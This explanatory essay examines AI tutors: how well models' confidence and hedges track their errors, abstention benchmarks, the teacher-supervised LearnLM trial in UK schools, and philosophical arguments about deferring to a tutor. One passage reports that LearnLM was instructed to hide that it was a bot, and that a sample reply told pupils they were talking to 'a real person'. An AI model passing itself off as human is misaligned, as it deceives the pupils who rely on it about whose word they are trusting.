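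GPT-5.6 Sol was much better calibrated than GPT-4o, OpenAI's model from two years earlier, when matching anonymous pieces of writing to the people who wrote them. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time with an average confidence of 64%, while GPT-4o was right 25% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. GPT-5.6 Sol also declined to answer in 15 sessions, sometimes explaining that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous sample. GPT-4o never declined. Not all recent models improved in this way. DeepSeek V4 also never declined and was among the most confident models in the study.

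In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only 10%. A well-calibrated model with the same average estimate would have settled about 62% of the problems it chose this way. For this model, though, the selection concentrated the test on problems whose difficulty it had underestimated.

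The gap between confidence and accuracy was about one point on one task, 16 on another and 51 on a third. None of these tasks resembles a pupil's algebra homework, and a school can't assume that a tutor's stated confidence is reliable for homework because it was reliable on a different task.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 somewhat older models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A right answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total before averaging, while a wrong answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.81. Someone who guessed at random among four options and honestly reported 25% confidence would score 0.1875.

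Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, who scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper relative of Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 0.367. It put nearly all of its answers either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. In every model family compared, the larger model did better than the smaller one from the same generation. So a school should test the model its tutor runs on, which may be cheaper than the company's best.

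### Knowing when to decline

Some models now decline to answer much more often than others. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures this with a test of difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and engineering. In October 2026 it released a version of the test without the questions that had become too easy. The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining.

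In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 was right most often, on 68% of questions. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it was wrong on about 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and gave wrong answers to only 11% of the questions it didn't get right. It was therefore right on about 59% of all the questions and wrong on about 5%, and it declined to answer the rest or answered them only in part. When the models gave a full answer, Gemini was right about 93% of the time and Claude about 76%.

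Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Claude scores 68 points and Gemini 59. With a one-point penalty, Gemini scores 54 and Claude 46. With a three-point penalty, which corresponds to a 75% threshold, Gemini would score about 45 and Claude about two. This last comparison is slightly unfair because the models weren't answering under such a heavy penalty and might have declined more often if they had been. But pupils at home don't usually state a penalty either. Both models would also be right much more often on ordinary homework than on these questions, which were chosen for their difficulty.

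A model that declines often may still decline the wrong questions. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether models follow an instruction to answer only if their chance of being right is above a stated threshold. He first set the threshold at 75% for 12 versions of four small open models, which declined 20% of the questions on average. When he added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain," they declined 91%.

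This apparent caution hardly depended on the threshold in the instruction. With the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share of questions the models declined by less than one percentage point. Without the line, they declined slightly fewer questions at the higher threshold, when they should have declined more. Some declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which makes no sense if the chance of being right hasn't changed. A teacher could test a tutor the same way by asking it a set of questions twice, once telling it to answer only if it is at least 50% sure and once only if it is at least 90% sure.

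The models mostly ignored the threshold even when they were told how likely they were to be right. In another test, Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it under the stated threshold. They only had to compare two numbers, but they averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule.

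Larger models respond to the threshold more than these did. Moon describes a 2026 test by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models declined more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than they would have by declining every question.

A separate rule can decide when to withhold a model's answer. Moon also asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its earlier answer was correct, and adjusted the probabilities it gave using questions with known answers. The rule withheld any answer whose adjusted probability fell below the threshold. At a 50% threshold, this worked better than adding the "I abstain" line. But when he based the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse than the added line at a 75% threshold. A company that tuned its tutor's warnings on algebra would have to check them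 again for geometry.

### Warnings that never change

Learners in a study by Tiffany Li and colleagues reported only about 15% of a statistics chatbot's errors. In a later study, from 2026, the team tested one version of such a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every reply and another that gave shorter replies. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the version that expressed uncertainty, but its effects on how much they learned were mixed.

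Learners couldn't have used a hedge on every reply to tell which answers were wrong. The simplest explanation is that it made them warier of all the answers. Suppose a tutor is right 90% of the time, and a constant hedge leads learners to reject 40% of its answers, right and wrong alike. Out of 1,000 answers, they would reject 40 wrong ones and 360 correct ones. If they then open the textbook, they may learn more than before, but if they give up on the question, they learn less. Li and colleagues concluded that designers need to make such signals more credible and keep learners working when they stop using the chatbot.

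Shorter replies helped learners detect errors of logic but didn't lead them to consult other resources more. This makes sense, because shorter replies are easier to read closely, and close reading can reveal a gap in an argument but not a false definition. Long replies may also make an answer seem better than it is. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reports that Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist, and his colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, regardless of their accuracy.

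Many chatbots carry a single general warning that they can make mistakes. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) tested such a warning on 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo. The pupils spent about half an hour over two lessons practising systems of linear equations on a computer. A cartoon fox called Maddox gave them hints and feedback.

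The researchers randomly chose 12 pupils in each of seven classes to see a pop-up saying that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The other pupils saw a message asking them only to read his messages carefully. The pop-up appeared each of the three times the program introduced a new method of solving the equations. Maddox made no mistakes, because the researchers had written his hints and feedback in advance and used no language model.

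Pupils who saw the warning asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many errors they made or how long they took. The researchers had planned to measure learning with a test before and after, but many pupils missed the second one because of cancelled classes. We therefore don't know whether the extra hints helped them learn.

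Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warned pupils may have been questioning the fox's feedback, or that the warning made them more aware of their own uncertainty. Pupils also sometimes click through hints just to reach the answer. Whatever the reason, the pupils responded to the warning about Maddox by asking Maddox for more help. A second hint can expose a contradiction in the first, but it can't confirm the first the way a textbook or a substitution could.

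The experiment couldn't test whether a warning helps pupils find errors, because there were none to find. But on Burge's view, a warning from the program itself might count as a reason not to believe it. If so, the warned pupils were less justified in believing the fox, even though every hint was correct.

### Learning what a confidence score means

A tutor's stated confidence can be useful even if the numbers are wrong, as long as it is higher when the tutor is more likely to be right. Suppose a tutor is right 60% of the time when it says it is 80% sure, and 95% of the time when it says it is 99% sure. A student who knew this could read "80% sure" as 60% and "99% sure" as 95%, and use those figures to decide which answers to check.

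Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn such a translation from experience. (This is ZhaoBin Li, not the Tiffany Li of the chatbot studies.) They recruited 200 adults online. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour an AI had supposedly found most common and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether they were correct. The colours were equally common, so participants could do better than chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

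The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the experiment. In the standard version, answers given with more than 50% confidence were usually right and those below 50% were usually wrong. The dividing line was around 75% in the overconfident version and around 25% in the underconfident version. In the reversed version, the AI was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence.

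| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people interpreted the confidence of the overconfident and underconfident AIs about as well as that of the standard one, but they found reversed confidence much harder to interpret. Li and Steyvers counted participants as non-learners if they were right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials. In the reversed version, 44% were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the others.

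The researchers explain these results with a formula for how likely a participant thinks the AI is to be right, v, when it reports confidence c:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the participant's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly she responds to differences in its confidence. After each trial, she adjusts both according to how far the result differed from what she expected. At the start, people thought that an AI reporting 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time. In the overconfident version, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 on average, while w rose to nearly 3. A participant with those average values would have given a "60%" answer about a 70% chance of being right at the start and about a 30% chance by the end. Such answers were almost never right, so 30% was still too high, but it was low enough for her to reject them.

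If a tutor always sounds equally sure or equally unsure, c never changes. A student can still learn how much to trust the tutor in general, but w can't help her tell one answer from another. She might learn that a tutor which always claims 98% confidence is right 82% of the time, but she can't learn from its claims which answers make up the other 18%. A tutor whose confidence varied but was always too high by the same amount would be more useful to her, provided she had enough feedback to notice.

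Students often don't get that feedback. The participants in this experiment got it within seconds on every trial, and the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of them correctly. A student would learn far more slowly if she found out whether her tutor was right on only about three answers a week, and if the tutor's confidence was a less reliable signal. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who got no feedback kept following an adviser that had been wrong every time.

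### What "likely" means

Tutors usually express doubt in words, which students may not understand as the model uses them. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the probabilities that people and models assign to phrases such as "probably not." The models' numbers differed significantly from people's for 13 of 17 phrases, as described in Ballon's *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*. People took "likely" to mean about two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it nearer four-fifths. People and models agreed much better on phrases like "almost certain."

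*We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for a probability of 80% when its reader takes the word to mean 65%. The reader then trusts the answer too little. She may waste time checking it, but she isn't misled into accepting an error. The mismatch is more dangerous when the word describes the risk of a mistake. Petridis and colleagues found that most models assign a higher probability to "unlikely" than people do, so a pupil who reads that a mistake is unlikely may picture a smaller risk than the probability the model assigns to the word.

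Tang and colleagues tested models that are now old. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 mostly newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign probabilities to 11 words and phrases. Their answers were close to the human averages, though modestly higher overall. The biggest difference was for "possible," which models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. But some people place the word near zero and others near 50%. A tutor that writes "it's possible I've misread your diagram" will therefore alarm some pupils much more than others, even if the model uses the word exactly as the average person does.

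A model can agree with people about what "likely" means, putting it at 70% when asked, yet use the word for answers that are right 95% or 40% of the time. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested models' use of such words more directly. They collected the numbers that people give to 115 expressions of uncertainty, used them to score the hedges in models' answers, and checked whether more heavily hedged answers were wrong more often.

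In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, the hedges predicted errors better than chance. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school-level mathematics problems, they did worse than chance, so a reader who took them at face value would have tended to check correct answers rather than incorrect ones. Duan and colleagues then used each model's right and wrong answers to work out new values for the hedges, which made them better predictors of errors. Li and Steyvers' participants learned the same kind of translation, but here a computer learned it from the answer key and thousands of examples.

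An AI tutor could write "likely (about 80%)" so that pupils don't have to guess what "likely" means. The company would still have to make sure that about 80% of the answers with that label are right.

### Doubt that a student can use

A student is justified in accepting a tutor's confident answers and checking its doubtful ones only if the tutor is more likely to be wrong when it expresses doubt, and she understands those expressions of doubt. She also needs some reason to think the doubts track errors in this way, and the tutor's own assurance is weak evidence. The best evidence would be a record, kept by her or more realistically by her class, of how often the tutor is wrong when it expresses doubt and how often when it doesn't.

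A tutor's flags are fairly easy to test. If the tutor is right 90% of the time and flags answers at random, about two of 20 flagged answers will be wrong. With the selective flags in the earlier example, about nine will be. Random flags would produce six or more errors only about 1% of the time, so checking 20 flagged answers is usually enough to tell whether the flags are informative. Showing that the unflagged answers are safe takes more checks, because even after 60 correct ones in a row, the error rate could plausibly be nearly 5%.

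When a tutor expresses doubt, it also has to give the student something useful to do. Suppose a student photographs an inequality, and the tutor answers x < −4 but adds that it's only an AI and could easily be wrong, so she should double-check. The warning sounds modest and is true, but she doesn't know what to check or how, and she might not have needed the tutor if she could tell whether the answer was right.

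Suppose the tutor had written that it couldn't tell whether the mark before the 3 was a minus sign, that it had assumed so, and that the inequality sign should reverse only if the mark is a minus sign. The student could check the mark on her worksheet without knowing any more algebra. The tutor would also have separated a rule it has good grounds to state confidently from a reading of her handwriting that may be wrong. If the mark turned out to be a smudge, she would know which part of the answer to discard.

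How a student can check a tutor's answer depends on what the tutor is unsure of. If it is unsure of a date, it can give a range and suggest where to look up the year. If it is unsure of a calculation, it can suggest a number to substitute as a test. When a student asks whether her essay's argument is convincing, she may have no immediate way to check the tutor's opinion. The tutor can then help her write down the question for her teacher, and she can leave the argument as it is until the teacher answers.

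## An AI tutor whose messages teachers approved first

A teacher who reads an AI tutor's messages before a pupil does can check them in ways the pupil can't. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes a trial that Google and Eedi, a British company with an online mathematics platform, ran in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. In the trial, 17 qualified teachers worked as tutors and supervised a model called LearnLM. They could send each message it drafted, edit it or write a new one, and they had to keep revising until they were happy to send the message as their own.

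### How the trial worked

The 165 pupils were aged 13 to 15 and used Eedi in class for an hour a week. Each multiple-choice question has one right answer and three wrong ones, and Eedi has matched each wrong answer to a common misconception. A pupil who got the first question on a topic wrong received help and then tried the question again.

When they chose a wrong answer, 91 pupils got a static hint, a short message Eedi had written in advance for that answer. The other 74 got a live text chat. After each mistake, the platform randomly connected them either to a human tutor working alone or to LearnLM supervised by a tutor. The same pupils and tutors took part in both kinds of chat, so a difference between the two is unlikely to come from differences in the pupils' ability or the tutors' skill.

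LearnLM was a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training for teaching. Each time, the platform gave it the question's full text, the pupil's wrong answer, explanations of the misconception behind that answer and of the correct answer, and the pupil's year group and predicted score. In one sample prompt, a pupil must evaluate 2r² − 4r when r = −2, and the prompt includes the working, 2 × 4 + 8 = 16. The model had to turn this material into short questions that would help the pupil find her mistake, and it had instructions not to give her the answer. It didn't need to solve the problem or work out what had gone wrong, because the prompt already included both explanations.

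### What pupils learned

Tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The figure is 76.4% if it includes drafts where they changed only one or two characters, usually to delete an emoji. Pupils did much better after either kind of chat than after a hint.

| Help received | Right on second try at the same question | Right on any later question on the topic | Right on first question of the next topic |
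|---|---|---|---|
| Static hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| Supervised LearnLM | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The last column is the best test of learning, because it covers a new topic and pupils answered before getting help with it. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors there was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to +12.4. So human tutors alone could have been slightly better, or the supervised AI could have been better by about twice the estimate. The researchers put the probability that the supervised AI helped more at 93.6%. This is encouraging for a small trial, but Eedi went further and claimed in the title of its press release that AI tutoring with a human in the loop outperforms human-only support.

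The comparison also leaves out pupils who didn't reach the next topic on the same day. Pupils reached it after 328 of the 467 supervised sessions and 376 of the 504 sessions with a human tutor alone. Supervised sessions lasted longer in a simulation the researchers ran later, so a few more of the slower pupils may have run out of lesson time after them. That would make the AI look slightly better than it was, although the difference in how often pupils reached the next topic could easily be due to chance.

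In Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, the company's behavioural scientist, Bibi Groot, suggests that LearnLM had an advantage because it asked pupils to explain their thinking, while the human tutors tended to identify a misconception and fix it as fast as they could. One tutor called LearnLM's approach "feedback I would like to give if I had more time."

A simpler explanation is that two tutors are better than one. A reader commenting on Eedi's *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children* pointed out that pupils in supervised sessions in effect had a second tutor, who improved the first one's messages. Human tutors working alone had nobody to improve theirs. The trial therefore supports using an AI to help a teacher, but it didn't test the AI teaching by itself.

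### What the 0.1% error rate counts

The researchers found factual errors in five drafts (0.14%), which they round to 0.1%. Google advertises LearnLM by claiming that only 0.1% of all messages contained factual errors.

To support that claim, someone would need to have checked all the messages for errors. The researchers write that they audited the full set of drafts, but they describe only counting the 2,691 that tutors approved unchanged. The search for errors covered the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten. A Gemini model first sorted these by the apparent purpose of the change, and then expert tutors reviewed each pair of original and final messages. According to the appendix, tutors flagged false or harmful content during this sorting, which applied only to changed drafts.

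Nobody checked the approved drafts afterwards for errors that supervisors had missed. The five errors are therefore only the ones that supervisors caught, and 0.14% is a minimum for the model's error rate. Suppose the supervisors caught 44% of errors, as experts did when researchers falsified an AI system's ratings of teaching videos in the EduPanel study. LearnLM would then have made about 11 errors, six of which would have reached pupils. If the supervisors caught only 10%, it would have made about 50, an error rate of 1.4%, which is still low but about 14 times the advertised figure.

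A second check of the approved drafts would have narrowed this range. If someone who had not supervised the chats had checked 300 randomly chosen approved drafts and found no errors, the researchers could have concluded with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of approved drafts contained errors.

The five errors were also fairly mild. In one draft, LearnLM told a pupil that she had described a probability of 0.9 as "certain" when she had chosen "impossible." In another, it asked about three numbers when there were two, and a third contained a stray Chinese phrase. None of the five taught a false rule. A pupil could have spotted some of them on her own, since she knows which answer she chose.

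LearnLM also had few opportunities to say anything false. It was given the correct answer and mostly asked questions, and a question such as "What's 2x − 10x?" asserts very little. A tutor that explains a method in three paragraphs makes many more claims per message, so LearnLM's error rate per message can't be applied to it.

Messages can also be unhelpful without being false. About a third of the tutors' changes (some 311 messages) were meant to improve factual or contextual clarity. For example, LearnLM drafted a question asking a pupil what subtracting 0 from 20 meant in the context of a graph, and the tutor instead asked how many students were in the class. The most common reason for a change, at 44.3%, was pacing. LearnLM kept questioning pupils who had already understood, and some of them lost patience.

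### What approval gives the pupil

Hardwig's chain of authorities must end with someone who has the evidence. A supervising teacher is that person, because she can see the pupil's answer, knows the mathematics and has read this particular message. The pupil can then rely on the teacher's competence without having a view about the model's.

Whether an AI can give testimony also matters less when a teacher has approved its message. A teacher who sends an AI's draft as her own message vouches for what it says, as a head teacher does when she signs a letter her secretary drafted. Goldman counts other experts' appraisals as evidence for a novice. Those appraisals usually concern a person or product in general, but here the teacher has approved the specific message the pupil is reading.

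The value of this approval depends on how often the supervisor stops a wrong message. Suppose one draft in 100 is wrong. If the supervisor catches 80% of the wrong drafts, about one message in 500 will mislead a pupil. If she catches 10%, about one in 110 will, which is hardly better than having no supervisor. Pupils see only the messages that got through, so they can't tell which kind of supervisor they have.

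A pupil in the trial couldn't tell whether an AI was involved in her chat. The researchers had told pupils that tutors might use AI support, but the screen looked the same whether or not a chat used it. LearnLM was instructed not to reveal that it was a bot, and one of its sample replies to rude pupils said they were speaking to "a real person."

This concealment did little to weaken the pupil's reasons for trusting the messages during the trial, because a teacher approved every one. It would matter if a school later removed the teacher and left the screen unchanged. The pupil would then keep trusting the messages for a reason that no longer held, and she couldn't tell this from the chat.

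### How approval can weaken

The tutors in the trial clearly read the drafts they approved, since they changed a quarter of them, sometimes only to replace "nearly" with "not quite." But someone who reads a message closely for tone can still miss a wrong number.

They also had little practice at catching false statements. Only five errors are known, so at least 12 of the 17 tutors went through the whole trial without correcting one that the later review recognized. A supervisor who has approved hundreds of sound drafts has good reason to expect the next one to be sound, and so may check it less carefully. One tutor said she had become disappointed when a session came without AI suggestions. The tutors' average comfort with AI tools rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5. This may reflect good experiences with LearnLM, but the researchers give only one approval rate for all seven weeks, so it is unclear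 whether tutors checked less carefully as they grew more comfortable.

Workload is a more obvious threat. In the simulation, colleagues playing pupils started a new chat with each of six tutors every minute until the tutor could no longer keep up. Tutors managed an average of 2.3 simultaneous chats alone and 3.5 when supervising LearnLM. Chats lasted 5.1 minutes on average with LearnLM and 3.9 minutes without it. Spread over 3.5 chats, 5.1 minutes gives a tutor about 87 seconds for each. With roughly eight drafts in a chat, the tutor has about 11 seconds to read the pupil's reply, read the draft and decide whether to send it.

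That is probably enough time to check "−8 − 4 is?" but not a long explanation. The figure is for tutors at full capacity, and during the trial they were often less busy. But there is a financial incentive to keep them at full capacity. The researchers estimate that supervision then costs 86p per session, compared with £1.00 for a tutor alone. The model accounts for less than half a penny of the 86p, so almost the only way to make supervised tutoring cheaper is to give each message less of a teacher's attention.

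A different design might keep supervisors more alert. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes Tutor CoPilot, which offers a tutor three suggested replies that she can choose from, edit or regenerate. Choosing well requires comparing them, though a hurried tutor could just send the first. In a 2024 trial with 1,000 elementary school pupils, those whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain was up to nine points for pupils of lower-rated and less experienced tutors, but these tutors may also be the least able to recognize a bad suggestion.

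A company could measure how well its supervisors check drafts by occasionally inserting a known error and blocking the message if the supervisor approves it. The share of planted errors that supervisors catch would show how reliable their approval is and give a better estimate of how many real errors they miss.

### Without a supervisor, or in another subject

Stanford SCALE concludes from the LearnLM trial that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own." The trial doesn't support this, because tutors reviewed every message before pupils saw it. Supervision probably improved LearnLM's drafts as well as the messages pupils saw, because the model wrote each draft in response to a conversation that a tutor had already corrected. If a model misreads a pupil's answer and no tutor corrects it, its later messages may build on the mistake.

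Daisy Christodoulou, who has no connection with Google or Eedi, calls the trial the best study of an AI tutor she has seen. In No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, she also estimates how many errors a pupil would see without supervisors. At the trial's 0.14% error rate, a pupil who exchanged 50 messages with the tutor in each of five lessons a week would see about 12 errors in a 35-week school year. This is a minimum, because the 0.14% counts only the errors that supervisors caught. If they caught only 44% of errors, the estimate would be about 28.

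A pupil at home with a general-purpose chatbot is further still from the trial's conditions. She types in or photographs her own question, so the chatbot has no answer key and no explanation of her likely misconception. Current models are much better at mathematics than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which may make up for the missing answer key on standard problems, but they still have to infer why she went wrong. Even Eedi's system can give the model a misconception the pupil doesn't have, if she picked her answer at random.

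The researchers attribute part of LearnLM's success to questions with precise answers and a fixed set of mistakes, and say their trial offers limited evidence about subjects like history or literature. No More Marking, which assesses pupils' writing, tried to get language models to ask specific questions about errors in a pupil's own text, but couldn't make them reliable enough. It now uses AI for more general advice on content and gives pupils ready-made multiple-choice questions on technical points.

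Approval is also a weaker guarantee for essay advice than for mathematics, because competent English teachers may disagree about whether a paragraph needs a quotation, while competent mathematics teachers will agree on whether 2r² − 4r equals 16 when r = −2. A pupil who gets approved advice about an essay is getting one qualified person's opinion, which is still worth having.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a randomized trial of a tutoring platform for long written answers in GCSE physics, chemistry and biology (exams English pupils take at about 16). Pupils who used it improved more in the short term than those who revised as usual. The researchers call the result preliminary because pupils dropped out and the follow-up was short. Medly, the company behind the platform, paid for the evaluation. Higher marks don't show how many of the tutor's individual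 comments were right.

Accuracy alone doesn't make a good tutor. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (1 December 2026) reports that teaching mathematics with AI was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) describes an AI tool that struggled to give pupils high-quality feedback. Most of the edits by LearnLM's supervisors addressed similar weaknesses, and only a handful corrected false statements. Langreo's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (2026) reports that emerging research suggests that the human tutor's level of involvement is a key factor in whether AI-assisted tutoring works.

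### The larger trials

Eedi and Google DeepMind began a larger trial in April 2026. AEA RCT Registry's *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) plans for about 1,200 pupils in ten UK schools, and Eedi's *Launched* reports that 1,525 took part at the start. Each pupil stays in one of four groups throughout. One group gets static content, one gets human tutors, and two get a supervised AI tutor. In one of the AI groups, the tutor also receives information about the pupil's past performance and misconceptions.

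The main outcome is pupils' scores on STAR Maths, a standardized mathematics test they take before and after the trial. The scores should show whether the gains last beyond the next question. The first trial could not show this because its pupils kept switching between human and AI help. Eedi expected to publish results by September 2026, but none had appeared by early December.

Those results won't settle whether the AI can work unsupervised, because a human tutor again reviews every message. A US trial planned for 2026–27 with at least 500 pupils won't settle it either, because the AI will also be supervised by humans, according to Eedi's *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate* (2026).

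*Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) describes a trial that began in September 2026 and is meant to follow about 15,000 pupils in 28 UK schools for a year. When a pupil in the Eedi group answers wrongly, an AI tutor opens a conversation, and a human tutor joins if the pupil asks for help. The registration doesn't mention anyone approving individual messages. If no one does, a pupil gets a human tutor's judgement only when she realizes she needs it. She may not realize it, since learners in Li and colleagues' statistics study reported only about 15% of their chatbot's errors.

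Eedi wants the AI to eventually run independently, with a human moderator who steps in when the system flags a conversation that has gone off track. Such flags could catch a pupil who is frustrated, rude or stuck. They would be less likely to catch a polite conversation in which the tutor explains a rule wrongly and the pupil thanks it, because nothing in it looks off track. A teacher who read every message would have a chance to notice the error.

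Homework usually has no moderator. In 2027, researchers will compare Gemini's Guided Learning mode with usual homework support for 13- and 14-year-olds in up to 51 English schools, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies*. After six weeks, pupils will take a mathematics assessment in class. A pupil who learned a false rule from the chatbot may lose marks for it, but her score won't show that the rule came from the chatbot.

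## When the student's answer conflicts with the tutor's

A student working at home has no teacher to approve the tutor's messages, and sometimes the tutor's answer conflicts with one she already has. Suppose her worksheet asks whether it is true or false that if a is greater than b, then a² is greater than b². She tries 3 and 2, then 10 and 4. The statement holds both times, so she writes "true." The tutor, which has been right about nearly everything she has checked, replies that the statement is false but doesn't yet give a reason.

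She has to decide which answer to believe and what to do with her two examples. On the preemption view, an authority's word should replace her own reasons instead of being added to them. On the total evidence view, the authority's word is one strong reason, which she should weigh together with her own.

### Preemption and the track-record argument

Joseph Raz developed the idea of preemption to explain political authority, and in a 2012 book Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) describes Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops because the law requires it. He still knows that he is in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but he doesn't weigh these facts. Similarly, the pupil would remember her two examples without letting them affect what she believes about the statement.

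The main support for preemption is Raz's track-record argument. Raz imagines someone who forms his own view and then gives extra weight to the authority's view whenever the two differ. His error rate falls to the authority's in the cases where he sides with it, but stays as high as before in the cases where he keeps his own view. He can therefore match the authority's accuracy only by following it every time.

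Zagzebski also describes experiments in which people and rats predict whether a red or a green light will flash next. If green flashes 75% of the time, rats pick green every time and are right 75% of the time. People pick green about 75% of the time, so if they can't tell when red is coming, they are right only about 62.5% of the time.

The argument works well for the pupil if the tutor is much more reliable than she is. Suppose she gets 60% of such true-or-false questions right, the tutor gets 95% right, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, the tutor alone is right on 380 and the pupil alone is right on 30. The tutor is therefore right on about 93% of the 410 questions on which they disagree.

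If she always adopts the tutor's answer, she gets 950 right. If she keeps her own answer in one disagreement out of five, without being able to tell which answer is right, she gets 880. On these figures, she should change her answer to "false."

### Reliability on this kind of question

The 93% figure depends on how often the tutor is right about this kind of question. If it is right only half the time, only the tutor is right on 200 of the 1,000 questions, and only the pupil is right on 300. The tutor is then right in only 40% of their disagreements, so the pupil should keep her own answer.

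If the tutor is right a proportion t of the time and the student a proportion s, and their errors are independent, the chance that the tutor is right when they disagree on a two-option question is

t(1 − s) / [t(1 − s) + s(1 − t)]

This is more than half whenever t is greater than s.

| Tutor's accuracy on this kind of question | Tutor right in disagreements, if the student is right 60% of the time | Tutor right in disagreements, if the student is right 90% of the time |
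|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | 68% |
| 80% | 73% | 31% |
| 60% | 50% | 14% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% |

A tutor's average accuracy can hide these differences. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 questions are standard and 100 are unusual, and the tutor gets every standard question right but only half of the unusual ones. Its average is still 95%. If the pupil is right 60% of the time on both kinds and can't tell them apart, she should always follow the tutor, because it is right in 93% of their disagreements. If she can tell them apart, she should follow the tutor on the standard questions and keep her own answers on the unusual ones. She would then get 960 questions right, ten more than the tutor.

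Raz's argument doesn't rule this out, because he assumes that "there is no other relevant information available." If the tutor often gets a certain kind of question wrong, that is relevant information. A student can sometimes find this pattern in checked answers if she has kept separate records for different topics.

She also needs to know how reliable she is on this kind of question, and 60% may be optimistic for unusual ones. If she gets only 30% of them right, a tutor that gets half of them right is correct in 70% of disagreements. Feeling sure is a poor guide to whether she is right. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, gives the example of the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which has a car behind it. The host opens another door that has no car behind it and lets the contestant switch to the remaining one. Switching raises the chance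 of winning from one-third to two-thirds, but about 85% of people don't switch, and many think it makes no difference. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments were also often wrong when they felt sure.

Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, defends preemption but thinks the track-record argument doesn't establish it. Raz's example was a decision about whether to sell some shares, where not deciding has the same result as deciding not to sell. With beliefs there is a third option, suspending judgment. If the pupil believed an answer only when she and the tutor agreed, she would accept 590 answers, of which 20 would be wrong, an error rate of 3.4% compared with the tutor's 5%.

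But she would also give up 380 correct answers she could have had by following the tutor. Whether that is worth it depends on how much worse it is to believe something false than to have no belief. She can also rely on the tutor for what she writes without deferring to it about what she believes. If the homework is due in the morning, she can write "false" because that is more likely to be right, and suspend judgment until her teacher marks it.

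Keren also points out that being better than the novice isn't enough to make someone an authority. He imagines an ignorant student, Al, who knows he would probably get a question wrong and that Sue, a second-year student, would do only slightly better. Al isn't justified in believing what Sue thinks just because he has no better way to form a view. Similarly, if a tutor is right 65% of the time and the pupil 60%, the tutor is right in about 55% of their disagreements. That is a reason for the pupil to pick the tutor's answer in a quiz, but not to believe it. Keren thinks that to believe something on authority, a person must also be justified in thinking the authority has good reasons for it.

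### Weighing the tutor's answer with one's own

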